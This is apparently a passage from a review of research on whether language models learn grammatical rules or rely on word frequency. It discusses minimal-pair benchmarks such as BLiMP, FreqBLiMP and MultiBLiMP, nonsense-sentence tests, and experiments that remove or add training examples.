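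In their analysis of string probability, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues cite this work as an example of loosely matched pairs, which can underestimate what models know because the two sentences in each pair convey different messages. Loose matching could plausibly explain some of the drop from BLiMP to LI-Adger. It doesn't explain why a trigram model scored about as well as BabyBERTa, since both were tested on the same pairs. It can also help a model when the grammatical sentence has the more common message.

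The labels can also be questionable. One contrast in the set treats "Sarah counted the change accurately" as grammatical and "Sarah accurately counted the change" as ungrammatical, but speakers rated them almost identically, at 1.23 and 1.21 standard deviations above the mean. A model's preference for the second sentence would contradict the linguist's label but barely differ from ordinary speakers' ratings.

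### The effect of earlier sentences

BLiMP presents each sentence alone, although language models learn from long stretches of text. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) added up to 1,000 tokens of other sentences before both members of each pair. They tested GPT-2 and five models from the OPT family, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters.

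Placing unrelated Wikipedia sentences before the test pair had no significant effect on accuracy, which suggests that testing sentences in isolation does little harm. Grammatical sentences from the same paradigm raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences from the same paradigm lowered accuracy sharply, by more than 70 points for the largest model, which then chose the ungrammatical sentence most of the time. When the earlier sentences broke other grammatical rules, the same model's accuracy fell by at most 20 points.

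This fits the idea that the margin measures how improbable an error is. After dozens of sentences with the same error, a good predictor should expect another. A minimal-pair test therefore measures which sentence a model rates as more likely to come next in a particular text, and that preference can reverse while the rules of English stay the same. People would presumably still recognise the errors, though the experiment had no human participants.

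The reversal also counts against the simplest frequency account. The earlier sentences mostly used different words from the test pair, so the model must have picked up something more general than a word sequence. Sinha and colleagues suggest it was an abstract feature such as acceptability. They found that shared words and shared grammatical relations explained little of the effect, with correlations of at most 0.18 and 0.11. But they measured overlap across whole sentences, which could easily miss a regularity that depends on one word. For example, in the paradigms where every ungrammatical sentence contains "ever", a model could simply learn from the earlier sentences to expect another "ever". The hand-written rules show that many of BLiMP's paradigms contain regularities of this kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models picked up the grammatical rule being broken or a shortcut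 that accompanied it.

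## Do models keep their preferences when the words are rare or the sentence is nonsense?

Sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" offer a way to test grammar without help from meaning or familiar word combinations. If a model prefers "the dogs bark" to "the dogs barks" only because "dogs bark" is a familiar combination, it should lose its preference for the grammatical form when the sentence is nonsense.

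### Agreement in grammatical nonsense

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tested whether models keep number agreement in nonsense sentences. They took real sentences from four languages in which two words agree in number, with at least three words between them. They replaced every content word with a random one of the same part of speech and inflection. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find" after the same opening words.

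The table gives the accuracy of a 5-gram model and of recurrent networks, trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia per language.

| Language | 5-gram, real sentences | 5-gram, nonsense | Network, real sentences | Network, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 63.9% | 52.8% | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| English | 63.4% | 43.4% | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 72.1% | 61.7% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Russian | 73.5% | 56.8% | 96.1% | 88.8% |

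On nonsense sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as always choosing the more common of the two forms. The networks' scores fell by 7 to 14 points but remained far above the 5-gram model's, so stored word sequences can't explain their success. This favours the categorical reading, at least for agreement. Another network, which processed only five words at a time, also beat the 5-gram model on nonsense in every language. It used no more context than the 5-gram model, so its advantage probably came from treating similar words alike.

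Italian speakers given the same choices also did worse on nonsense sentences, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 88.4%, about as much as the network's.

The English results come from only 41 original sentences and two constructions. Replacing the words lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause separated the subject from its verb. With two joined verbs, as in the example above, it raised accuracy from 67.5% to 82.5%, because the replacements removed ambiguities like "if you have any questions or needs", where "needs" can be a noun. The procedure also ignored which verbs take objects, so it produced sentences like "It stays the shuttle", which is ungrammatical even though its verb agrees with its subject.

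Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, gave BERT a harder version of the test. They generated 10,000 nonsense sentences for each of nine structures, and gave any noun between the subject and the verb the opposite number from the subject. BERT lost little accuracy on simple sentences like "The window fails", but fell close to chance on sentences like "The gift in the origins reflects".

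They also replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. In the structures with an intervening noun, replacing words close to the verb generally hurt performance more than replacing the subject. A rule that links the verb to its subject shouldn't depend on the words in between, so this result supports the frequency explanation for these structures. BERT also often did better on the Wikipedia sentences, which came from its training data, than on other sensible sentences. This suggests that it had memorised some of the patterns.

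In a follow-up, *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) analysed the choices of 270 people between pairs like "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings". Like BERT, people made more errors on nonsense, especially when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, though BERT's accuracy generally fell further on those sentences. A drop in accuracy on nonsense is therefore compatible with knowing the rule, and BERT seems to differ from people mostly in degree.

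### Unlikely verbs and rare nouns

These nonsense sentences combine fairly common words in unfamiliar ways, so they don't show what happens when the words themselves are rare. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) tested many more verbs than these tests usually include. On BLiMP's subject–verb agreement sentences, the largest GPT-2 preferred the correct form 91% of the time with the original verbs, but only 75% of the time across a list of 1,265. One version of BERT, tested on sentences like "The mouse that the cats chase runs", scored over 94% on verbs to which it assigned high probability in context and under 80% on the least likely ones.

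That supports the frequency reading, since a fully general agreement rule would work for any verb. But part of GPT-2's drop has another explanation. GPT-2 sees only the words before the verb, and after "The officer", "experience" could be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". Unlikely verbs also aren't necessarily rare. Newman and colleagues left out verbs that the models split into several tokens, which probably removed most of the rare ones.

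By contrast, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, found that a noun's frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in performance. They put hundreds of nouns into agreement and reflexive sentences and averaged each noun's margin over 500 sentences per task. The nouns appeared between about 100 and a million times in the model's own training text or a similar corpus.

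The same nouns consistently produced better results across tasks and models, so the differences between nouns were real, but something other than frequency caused them. A difference in method may also explain part of the contrast with the results on verbs. Yu and colleagues averaged the margins for singular and plural subjects, which cancels a model's general preference for one verb form. Newman and colleagues scored each choice separately, so that preference could lower accuracy.

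### The same contrasts with rarer words

These studies cover only agreement and reflexives. FreqBLiMP, which White and Arase published in September 2026, covers all 67 of BLiMP's paradigms. They generated 1,000 new pairs for each paradigm in each of three frequency bands, choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives by their Zipf values. The typical word in the very rare band is over 100 times less frequent than the typical word in the common band. They did not control the frequency of names or function words such as "the" and "that".

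| Band | Zipf range | Approximate word frequency | Example, with the ungrammatical verb second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5–5.5 | 3 to 300 per million words | Andrea isn't avoided / responded by Irene |
| Rare | 2.4–3.2 | 1 per 600,000 to 4 million words | All fitters are lauded / toiled by most laymen |
| Very rare | 1.2–2.2 | 1 per 6 to 60 million words | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman |

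As expected, sentences with rarer words were much less probable. The log probability per word of the grammatical sentences fell by 2.58 on average from the most common words to the rarest. This makes each word about 13 times less probable, and an eight-word sentence nearly a billion times less probable.

Accuracy hardly changed. The table shows the results for seven base models, with the changes calculated before rounding.

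| Model | Common | Rare | Very rare | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |

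The average margin fell only from 2.70 to 2.62, which means the grammatical sentence went from being about 15 times as probable as its partner to about 14 times. Hu and colleagues would predict this, because on their account the message a pair shares cancels out however improbable it is.

It is also strong evidence against the simplest frequency explanation, that a model prefers the grammatical sentence because those words often appeared together in its training data. Larger models weren't more robust than smaller ones, and in both the Gemma and Qwen families the larger model lost more.

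### Endings and knowledge of particular words

The small average drop hides large changes in individual paradigms. The table gives some of them, averaged over the seven models.

| Contrast | Common | Very rare | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passives, first paradigm | 80.4% | 65.8% | −14.7 |
| Passives, second paradigm | 81.6% | 71.4% | −10.2 |
| Which of two people "herself" refers to | 66.4% | 55.6% | −10.7 |
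| Gender of a reflexive ("himself" / "itself") | 97.4% | 90.1% | −7.3 |
| Number of a reflexive ("themselves" / "itself") | 97.8% | 95.2% | −2.6 |
| All argument-structure paradigms | 74.8% | 70.7% | −4.1 |
| All determiner–noun agreement paradigms | 92.5% | 93.2% | +0.7 |
| All subject–verb agreement paradigms | 83.4% | 85.8% | +2.5 |

White and Arase attribute the pattern to the source of the information needed to choose the verb form. In "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes", the word "a" and the missing "-s" on "yokel" show that the subject is singular, so someone who has never seen the word "yokel" can still reject "chafe".

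Both verbs in the pair "Splicers weren't readjusted" and "Splicers weren't flounced" end in "-ed", so their endings don't show which sentence is grammatical. The second is bad only because "flounce" doesn't take an object. The rule that passives need a verb that takes an object is general, but whether it takes one depends on the verb, so a speaker could know the rule perfectly and still have to guess about "flounce".

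Such facts are hard to learn from a few examples. *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) points out that learners can infer whether a verb takes an object only from indirect negative evidence, or evidence from absence. Two encounters with "flounce" provide very little of this evidence, which may also guide speakers' judgements of Polish verbs. A verb that takes an object may still not form a good passive, as "An hour was lasted by the meeting" shows. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) found that speakers accept the passive more readily with some verbs than with others, and that a neural model's preferences were largely similar.

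Gender works the same way. FreqBLiMP pairs "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself" with a version that swaps the two people. "Herself" has to refer to the subject of its own clause, so the first sentence is the correct one if a bhikkhuni is a woman (she is a Buddhist nun) and the songster is a man. A model that has learned the rule but not the words can't choose between the two sentences. The clearest comparison is between the two reflexive agreement paradigms in the table. Accuracy fell nearly three times as much for gender, which depends on the noun's meaning, as for number, which usually shows in the noun's ending.

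The agreement results therefore favour the categorical reading, but the drops on passives and gender don't support one reading over the other. A model would fail on verbs it hadn't learned whether it had a rule for passives or had learned passives verb by verb.

Rarer words even helped with some kinds of agreement. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, they raised accuracy from 66.3% to 74.7%. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" can mislead the model towards "have". Replacing "sergeants" with the rarer "zombis" weakens this effect. So familiar word sequences do influence the models' choices, and here they lowered accuracy.

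### Pairs that favour the more common word

Rarity can also affect the two sentences of a pair unequally. "All girls are tedious to treasure" is grammatical, but "All girls are supposed to treasure" isn't, because "treasure" lacks an object. In another paradigm, words like "supposed" are the correct choice over words like "tedious".

English has many rare adjectives like "tedious" but few rare words that behave like "supposed". In the rare band, all the words like "tedious" fell within the intended frequency range, but only about 11% of those like "supposed" did, so White and Arase filled the gaps with the nearest words available. From the common to the rare band, accuracy fell from 46.8% to 27.3% where words like "tedious" were right, and rose from 77.5% to 90.4% where words like "supposed" were right. In both paradigms, the models shifted towards words like "supposed", which were the more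 common ones in the rare band, as the frequency reading predicts. White and Arase are right to treat these paradigms with caution, because they don't show how rarity alone affects a grammatical preference.

Function words raise a different problem, because their frequency doesn't change between the bands. Some BLiMP pairs contrast "that" with words like "who". When "that" was correct, the models scored 96.0% with common words and 94.9% with very rare ones, but when it was wrong they scored only 24.7% and 23.1%. As with the 5-gram model, a general preference for "that" would produce this pattern. The scores barely change as the nouns and verbs get rarer, so a stable score doesn't by itself show knowledge of grammar.

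### Word combinations missing from a large corpus

White and Arase also checked whether familiar word combinations could explain the stable average. They extracted pairs of related content words, such as a verb and its object, and looked them up in the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), which contains about a billion words.

| Sentences | Word pairs not found in COCA | Average accuracy |
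|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | 9.3% | 79.7% |
| Common | 17.7% | 77.5% |
| Rare | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| Very rare | 86.3% | 76.0% |

Accuracy fell by 3.7 points as the share of unattested pairs rose from 9.3% to 86.3%. More than half of that drop came between the original sentences and the common band, where most words were still familiar, so the drop seems to come mainly from rebuilding the sentences. Familiar combinations helped a little. Among sentences from the same paradigm and band, accuracy was 78.0% for the quarter with the best-attested combinations and 75.8% for the quarter with the least-attested.

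This result is evidence against memorised combinations of content words, but it doesn't rule out frequency as an explanation. Modern models train on trillions of words, so a pair missing from COCA could still appear many times in their training data. The check also covered only content words, while the choice between "this reformist" and "these reformist" depends mainly on the determiner and the noun. "This reformist" may well be in the training data even if "antagonize" and "reformist" never occur together.

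### How people do with the same words

If rare words make a sentence hard for people too, a model's errors may reflect vocabulary more than grammar. White and Arase had three native English speakers judge 720 pairs from 12 paradigms, and let them answer that they couldn't decide. In eight of the paradigms the models had done worse, and three were controls where they hadn't.

On the declining paradigms, when people made a choice, they were correct 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. The share of cases they couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and over half of the undecided cases with very rare words were due to a word they didn't know. Only about 59% of all judgements on very rare items were correct choices. On the control paradigms, people's accuracy stayed at about 98% in all three frequency bands.

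Models can't decline to answer in this kind of test, so their scores are hard to compare directly with people's. If people had guessed whenever they couldn't decide, and half of those guesses had been right, their accuracy would have been about 90% with common words and 75% with very rare ones. The models' accuracy, measured on these items by their probability of answering "Yes" when asked if a sentence was acceptable, fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On that rough estimate, people's accuracy fell about twice as much, probably because the models have learned more rare words. The models' drop therefore doesn't seem to show that they lack a grammatical rule that people have.

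Some of the generated sentences were also poor. When White and Arase kept only pairs where at least two of the three people had chosen the intended sentence, the models' drop shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so poor sentences explain only part of the drop. Unnatural wording doesn't explain it, since people rated the control sentences at least as unnatural. Because there were only three judges and each band used different sentences, the human results are more useful for checking the materials than for measuring how rarity affects people.

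### Frequency in the model's own training text

FreqBLiMP's frequencies come from outside corpora, so a word in the very rare band might be fairly common in one model's training data. The steady fall in sentence probability suggests that the bands are roughly right on average, but it doesn't show how often a model has seen a particular word, such as "flounce". Rare words also take more tokens, but accuracy still fell by 2.4 points on average when White and Arase compared pairs with similar token counts.

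The test uses only English sentences built from templates, and results for individual phenomena can depend on how the sentences are built. White and Arase described an earlier version in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*. They swapped words in existing BLiMP sentences and used four models of up to 8 billion parameters. In that version too, margins had almost no relation to word frequency. But determiner–noun agreement fell by 3.6 points from common to very rare words, whereas it held steady in the September version. Argument structure fell by a similar amount in both versions, so that result is more secure.

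In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested 16 small models whose training texts, of 10 or 100 million words, could be searched, so they didn't have to rely on word frequencies from other texts. They grouped test words by how often they occurred in the training text, from over 512 times down to once. The grammar tests also included forms that never occurred there, such as the plural of a noun that appeared only in the singular.

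Their agreement test starts with two correct sentences, such as "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze", and swaps the nouns to make two incorrect ones. Each noun then appears once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one, so its own frequency favours neither. For the models trained on 10 million words, the average rank correlation between word frequency and agreement accuracy was 0.90 with this balanced design and −0.18 without it. So unbalanced pairs can hide an effect of frequency, which is a reason for some caution about FreqBLiMP's small drops.

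The table shows how much accuracy fell from the most common words to the rarest, in percentage points.

| Test | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning ("The boat is sleeping on the mat") | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Choice of inflection ("He couldn't sleeping last night") | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement ("The strategists analyzes") | 12.6 | 7.9 |

In models whose training word counts are known, rarity did the most damage where the choice depended on what a particular word means and the least where it depended on matching endings, the same order as in FreqBLiMP. The drop on agreement was larger than in FreqBLiMP, but these models were trained on far less text, and their rarest words appeared in it once or never.

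Tokenization may explain why models remain so accurate on word endings. If a model splits "strategists" into "strategist" and "s", it can use the "s" without learning anything about the word "strategist". Algayres and colleagues trained versions of one model on whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The smaller the units, the better the model did on inflection and agreement, and the character version lost only a little accuracy on rare words.

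A model that relies on the "s" has learned a pattern that extends to new words, unlike a list of memorised sequences, but the pattern is narrower than a category of plural nouns. In FreqBLiMP's determiner–noun paradigms with irregular plurals, models also kept their preferences when the words were very rare, which seems to be evidence for the broader category. But rare irregular plurals often have familiar endings, like the "-men" in "laymen", so the models could still be matching endings.

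## What do models learn when a construction is rare or removed from training?

To tell whether a model handles "laymen" by its ending or by a general category of plural nouns, researchers would need to know which plurals appeared in its training text. Developers rarely release that text. Even when researchers can search it, the evidence is only correlational, because rare words also differ from common ones in meaning, length and number of tokens. Some researchers therefore train their own models on text they have changed.

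Researchers can remove a construction from the training data, leave in only a few examples, or add more. If a model trained without any examples still prefers the grammatical sentence, it must have learned the preference from other sentences. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may have no general rule, or it may have one but lack a fact about a particular word. If adding examples raises accuracy, the model learned something from them, though not necessarily the rule.

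### Varying how often a verb appears

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They hid the verb in a sentence and checked whether BERT gave the correct form ("adds" or "add") the higher probability. On nonsense sentences, BERT was wrong 15.6% of the time when the subject and verb had appeared together in training, and 17.6% when they never had. A model that had only memorized subject-verb pairs would have been wrong on half of the unseen ones.

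They then removed every sentence containing any of 60 common verbs, put some of them back, and trained new models. In one series, the singular and plural forms of each verb both appeared between 1 and 10,000 times. Errors fell steadily as that number rose, and BERT needed roughly 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural. In another series, one form stayed at 100 or 1,000 occurrences while the other varied from 1 to 10,000. The more common the competing form was, the more often BERT wrongly chose it.

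The same imbalance had a large effect in the original text. On nonsense sentences, BERT was wrong 2.2% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as its competitor, but 62.5% of the time when the correct form was at least 16 times rarer.

Wei and colleagues looked for the source of the errors using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract information from a model's internal activations. One probe predicted whether a verb form was singular or plural, and another predicted which number the sentence required. When both forms of a verb were equally frequent, the probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's. BERT's mistakes with rare verbs therefore seem to come mostly from failing to represent the verb's number, which is compatible with a general agreement rule.

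When one form was much more common than the other, the probe could still identify the number of the rarer form, but BERT tended to predict the common one. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT had learned a rule that its preference for the common form overrode, or had learned no rule. The first explanation seems more likely, given how well BERT did on unseen pairs. "Combat" was 102 times as common as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. A preference caused by such a large difference could hide knowledge of agreement, as a preference for "this" over "these" can.

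### Removing "a beautiful five days"

English allows "a beautiful five days in Texas", although normally "a" goes with a singular noun and numerals come before adjectives. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 examples of this construction in a corpus of 100 million tokens, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained small transformers with and without these examples.

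A model passed a test item only if it gave the correct phrase a higher SLOR than each of four damaged versions: one with the adjective and numeral swapped, and three that left out the article, the adjective or the numeral. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items. Those trained without the construction still passed 47%, while models that counted sequences of two or four words passed none. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which assumes the four comparisons are independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that scored the five versions at random would pass 20% of the time. The 47% pass rate is well above that too.

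A search for a construction can miss examples, so Misra and Mahowald tested whether a few missed examples could explain the result. They replaced 300 of the examples with an invented word order, such as "a five beautiful days". This hardly changed the models' results on either the invented order or the real one. In another condition, they replaced all the examples with the order "five beautiful a days". The resulting models passed only 37% of the tests on that order and about 43% on the real construction, which they had not seen.

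Something else in English must therefore help models learn the real construction. Phrases such as "a few days" also combine "a" with a plural noun, and sentences like "five miles is a long way to go" treat a plural measurement as a single thing. When Misra and Mahowald removed these from the training data as well, the scores for "a beautiful five days" fell substantially further. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference.

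The frequency of simple word orders also mattered. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numerals do, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Evening out the two frequencies was among the most damaging changes, and it also affected the model that counted four-word sequences. A preference for adjectives after "a" can't explain the whole result, because the models also had to reject "a beautiful days", which begins the same way. They seem to have relied on both the frequent word order and more abstract similarities between constructions.

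Misra and Mahowald also split the 2,448 examples into two halves, one with more varied words than the other. Training on the more varied half generally led to higher scores on new examples, as one would expect if a model learns from variety that a slot can take many different words.

### What counts as indirect evidence?

Patil and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia text to extend the removal method to 15 of BLiMP's contrasts or groups of contrasts. Removing the direct evidence for a contrast generally had modest effects, so they concluded that the models were learning from indirect evidence.

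Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for indirect evidence using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's preferences would change if one training sentence were weighted slightly more or less. For each of the 15 contrasts, they excluded the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the text) and trained new models. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points.

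The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did. They were much more similar in structure, meeting the structural conditions for direct evidence at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with pairs in which a relative clause separates the subject from "themselves". Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test did less damage, which counts against the idea that the models mainly need to see the test's words.

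Some of this evidence isn't very indirect, though. For determiner–noun agreement, the filter removed only examples with BLiMP's own nouns, so "those products" counted as indirect evidence for "this sketch". Learning from such examples shows that a preference extends to other nouns, but not that it came from a different construction. Dai and colleagues also used BLiMP pairs to choose the influential sentences, then tested the models on other pairs from the same templates. Some of the loss may therefore reflect the templates more than the grammar.

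Removal lowered accuracy more in a larger study, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and removed the direct evidence for four phenomena. With 1.3 billion tokens or more, accuracy fell to about chance or below on three of them. The models easily learned the fourth, tested with pairs like "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", but the filter may have missed some examples. The table gives the scores for two of the other three phenomena.

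| Training text | "I'm (not) playing anymore", full text | Same pairs, evidence removed | "Which girls ran" / "Which ran girls", full text | Same pairs, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million tokens | 34.0% | 18.0% | 21.8% | 12.6% |
| 130 million tokens | 41.0% | 26.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| 1.3 billion tokens | 73.0% | 46.0% | 39.3% | 27.8% |
| 5.6 billion tokens | 86.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% | 44.5% |

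The models without direct evidence for "anymore" also improved as the training text grew, from 18% to 54%, so they learned something from the remaining sentences. The scores below 50% may be partly due to length, because "not" makes the grammatical sentence one word longer. The results for "Which girls ran" are weaker evidence about the effect of removal, since even models trained on the full text reached only 58.7%.

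These results conflict less with those of Patil and colleagues than they seem to. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose phenomena that depend on rare sentence types or on a small set of words, such as "himself" and "anymore". A model can learn about clauses and negation from other sentences, but it can't easily learn from them that "anymore" needs a negative. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained only one model for each condition.

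Facts about single words seem hard to learn indirectly, even when the grammatical rule is common. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added made-up words to the training text. Models learned how to use such a word from sentences of the form "X loves herself", but failed to generalise from less direct ones like "X helping the child loves herself".

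### Adding the missing examples

If a model fails on a construction because it is rare in training, adding examples should fix the failure. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested this on the nine BLiMP paradigms where a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 scored worst, all below 50%. The model trained for 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text.

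For each paradigm, the researchers replaced 1% of the training text with documents written by a larger language model, GPT-OSS 120B. They gave GPT-OSS a sentence template, a genre and a few words to include, and asked for a natural text with at least one sentence that fitted the template. The million new tokens contained only about 3,000 such sentences. For a control model, they replaced 1% of the text with synthetic text that didn't target any paradigm.

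The last column of the table gives the best score any model reached on a paradigm after receiving text for one of the other eight. The examples show the grammatical sentences.

| Example | Original text | Untargeted text | Targeted text | Best with text for another paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the man who Ann met has ever won | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% | 45.4% |
| Each book is there disturbing Ann | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% | 21.8% |
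| Ann knows what the man that left bought | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% | 33.3% |
| Should Monica ever grin? | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% | 38.3% |
| It's herself who Ann criticized | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% | 50.8% |
| Who did Ann's touring Spain annoy? | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| John is fixing which bikes? | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% | 55.9% |
| Which man did Ann thank and Bob blame? | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% | 56.2% |
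| The women who helped Ann blamed themselves | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% | 51.9% |

Eight of the nine scores rose, by up to 48.5 points, and the overall BLiMP score stayed the same or rose slightly. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that too little data was the main cause of the eight failures. They note that their small model scored 78.9% on the "It's herself" pairs, while Llama-3-70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%. About 30 examples raised the small model's score on these pairs from 37.2% to 72.3%, though it saw each example 20 times.

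"Repaired" overstates the result for some of the eight, since two remained below 50% and two others reached only about 52%. The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the target. On the sentences about touring Spain, text written for questions like "Should Monica ever grin?" raised accuracy to 49.5%, almost as much as the targeted text did. Renduchintala and Bhatia report one score per condition and no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The gains for "only", "each" and "It's herself" are much larger than any the other texts produced.

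### A rule or a match to the test?

The added sentences followed the same templates as the grammatical test sentences, so a model could improve by learning the template. In the "It's herself" pairs, the ungrammatical version is "It's herself who criticized Ann". A model that has learned to assign a high probability to a noun after "It's herself who" will get these pairs right without linking "herself" to the person it refers to. In the "each" pairs, the grammatical sentence is odd, while the ungrammatical one, "There is each book disturbing Ann", starts with a very common phrase. Added examples that begin "Each book is there" can offset the grammatical sentence's disadvantage.

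A model that has learned a general rule should also do better on related sentences. The text that raised accuracy on sentences like "Ann knows what the man that left bought" from 23.8% to 41.2% did not improve accuracy on the shorter version of the same contrast, which went from 52.2% to 51.9%. On the long sentences without a gap, where "that" is correct, accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.4%. Some of the gain was therefore probably a general shift from "that" to question words. That shift can't explain all of the gain, because average accuracy on the two long paradigms still rose from 61% to 67%.

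The results for "only" are even harder to attribute to a rule. Another BLiMP paradigm has pairs like "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". The original model scored 55.1% on it, while the eight models trained on text targeting other paradigms scored between 74.0% and 97.1%, although none of that text was meant to teach "only". Perhaps more sentences in the synthetic documents began with "Only" than with "Even". Scores on "only" were similarly fragile in Dai and colleagues' study. Their models scored 82%, but removing the influential sentences lowered that score by 42 points more than removing random ones did.

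The paradigm that did not improve tests whether "themselves" agrees with the subject or with a nearer noun, as in "The women who helped Ann blamed themselves". The model trained with the targeted text scored 46.0%, and all the other models scored between 44.9% and 51.9%, so the small drop means little. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the distance and the misleading noun make this contrast hard, and that models may need many more examples to learn it.

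The design of the added text may be just as important. The template doesn't require the two nouns to differ in number or gender. "The woman who helped the girl blamed herself" fits the template, but it is equally consistent with a rule that "herself" agrees with the nearest noun. In several of the other paradigms, word order or one particular word is enough to identify the correct sentence. Here, the model has to identify the subject, so this failure is a reason to doubt that the successes elsewhere reflect knowledge of structure. Adding only sentences in which the two nouns differ would show whether the model can learn the contrast.

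Some of the improvements may still involve rules. Lan and colleagues' network also improved after extra training on sentences with linked gaps. Those sentences were simpler than the test sentences, so the network is less likely to have improved by copying a template.

### The same question for whole languages

A whole language can also be rare in training. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2026) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a set of 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. They took sentences from annotated corpora and changed a word in each so that it no longer matched the word it should agree with in number, person or gender. They tested 42 models and estimated how common each language was in training from its share of a large collection of web pages.

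Llama-3-70B scored 97.8% on the most common tenth of the languages and 81.1% on the least common 60%. Gemma 3 27B scored 98.0% and 78.3%. Larger models did better. Llama-3-70B was significantly more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version in 48 languages and significantly less accurate in none. Further training to follow instructions lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average.

Languages that are common on the web might just have easier agreement systems. To check this, Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a set of small models that each learn a single language from at most one gigabyte of text. Among these models, the margin no longer increased with a language's share of the web. The Goldfish models also did significantly better than Llama-3-8B in 39 of 70 languages and significantly worse in only 7. So the large models' trouble with rare languages seems to come from how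 they were trained. They may have seen too little text in those languages, or each model's limited capacity may be split among too many languages. Jumelet and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

We can't tell from either explanation whether the models learn rules. Any learner needs exposure to a language to learn its agreement system, so we would expect accuracy to be linked to exposure even if the models learn rules.

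### Frequency in children's learning

Children, too, make fewer errors when the form they need is common and more when a competing form is common, according to child language research that Wei and colleagues cite. BERT showed both effects. Few linguists would conclude from these effects in children that adults have no general rule of agreement, so the same effects in a model can't show that it has none.

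Similar errors don't guarantee similar learning, however. Children sometimes say things like "Tommy laughed me", extending the pattern of "Dad boiled the water" too far, and later stop although adults rarely correct them. One proposal, called preemption, is that they stop because they keep hearing "made me laugh" where "laughed me" could have been used. Another, called entrenchment, is that every ordinary use of "laugh" counts as evidence against "laughed me".

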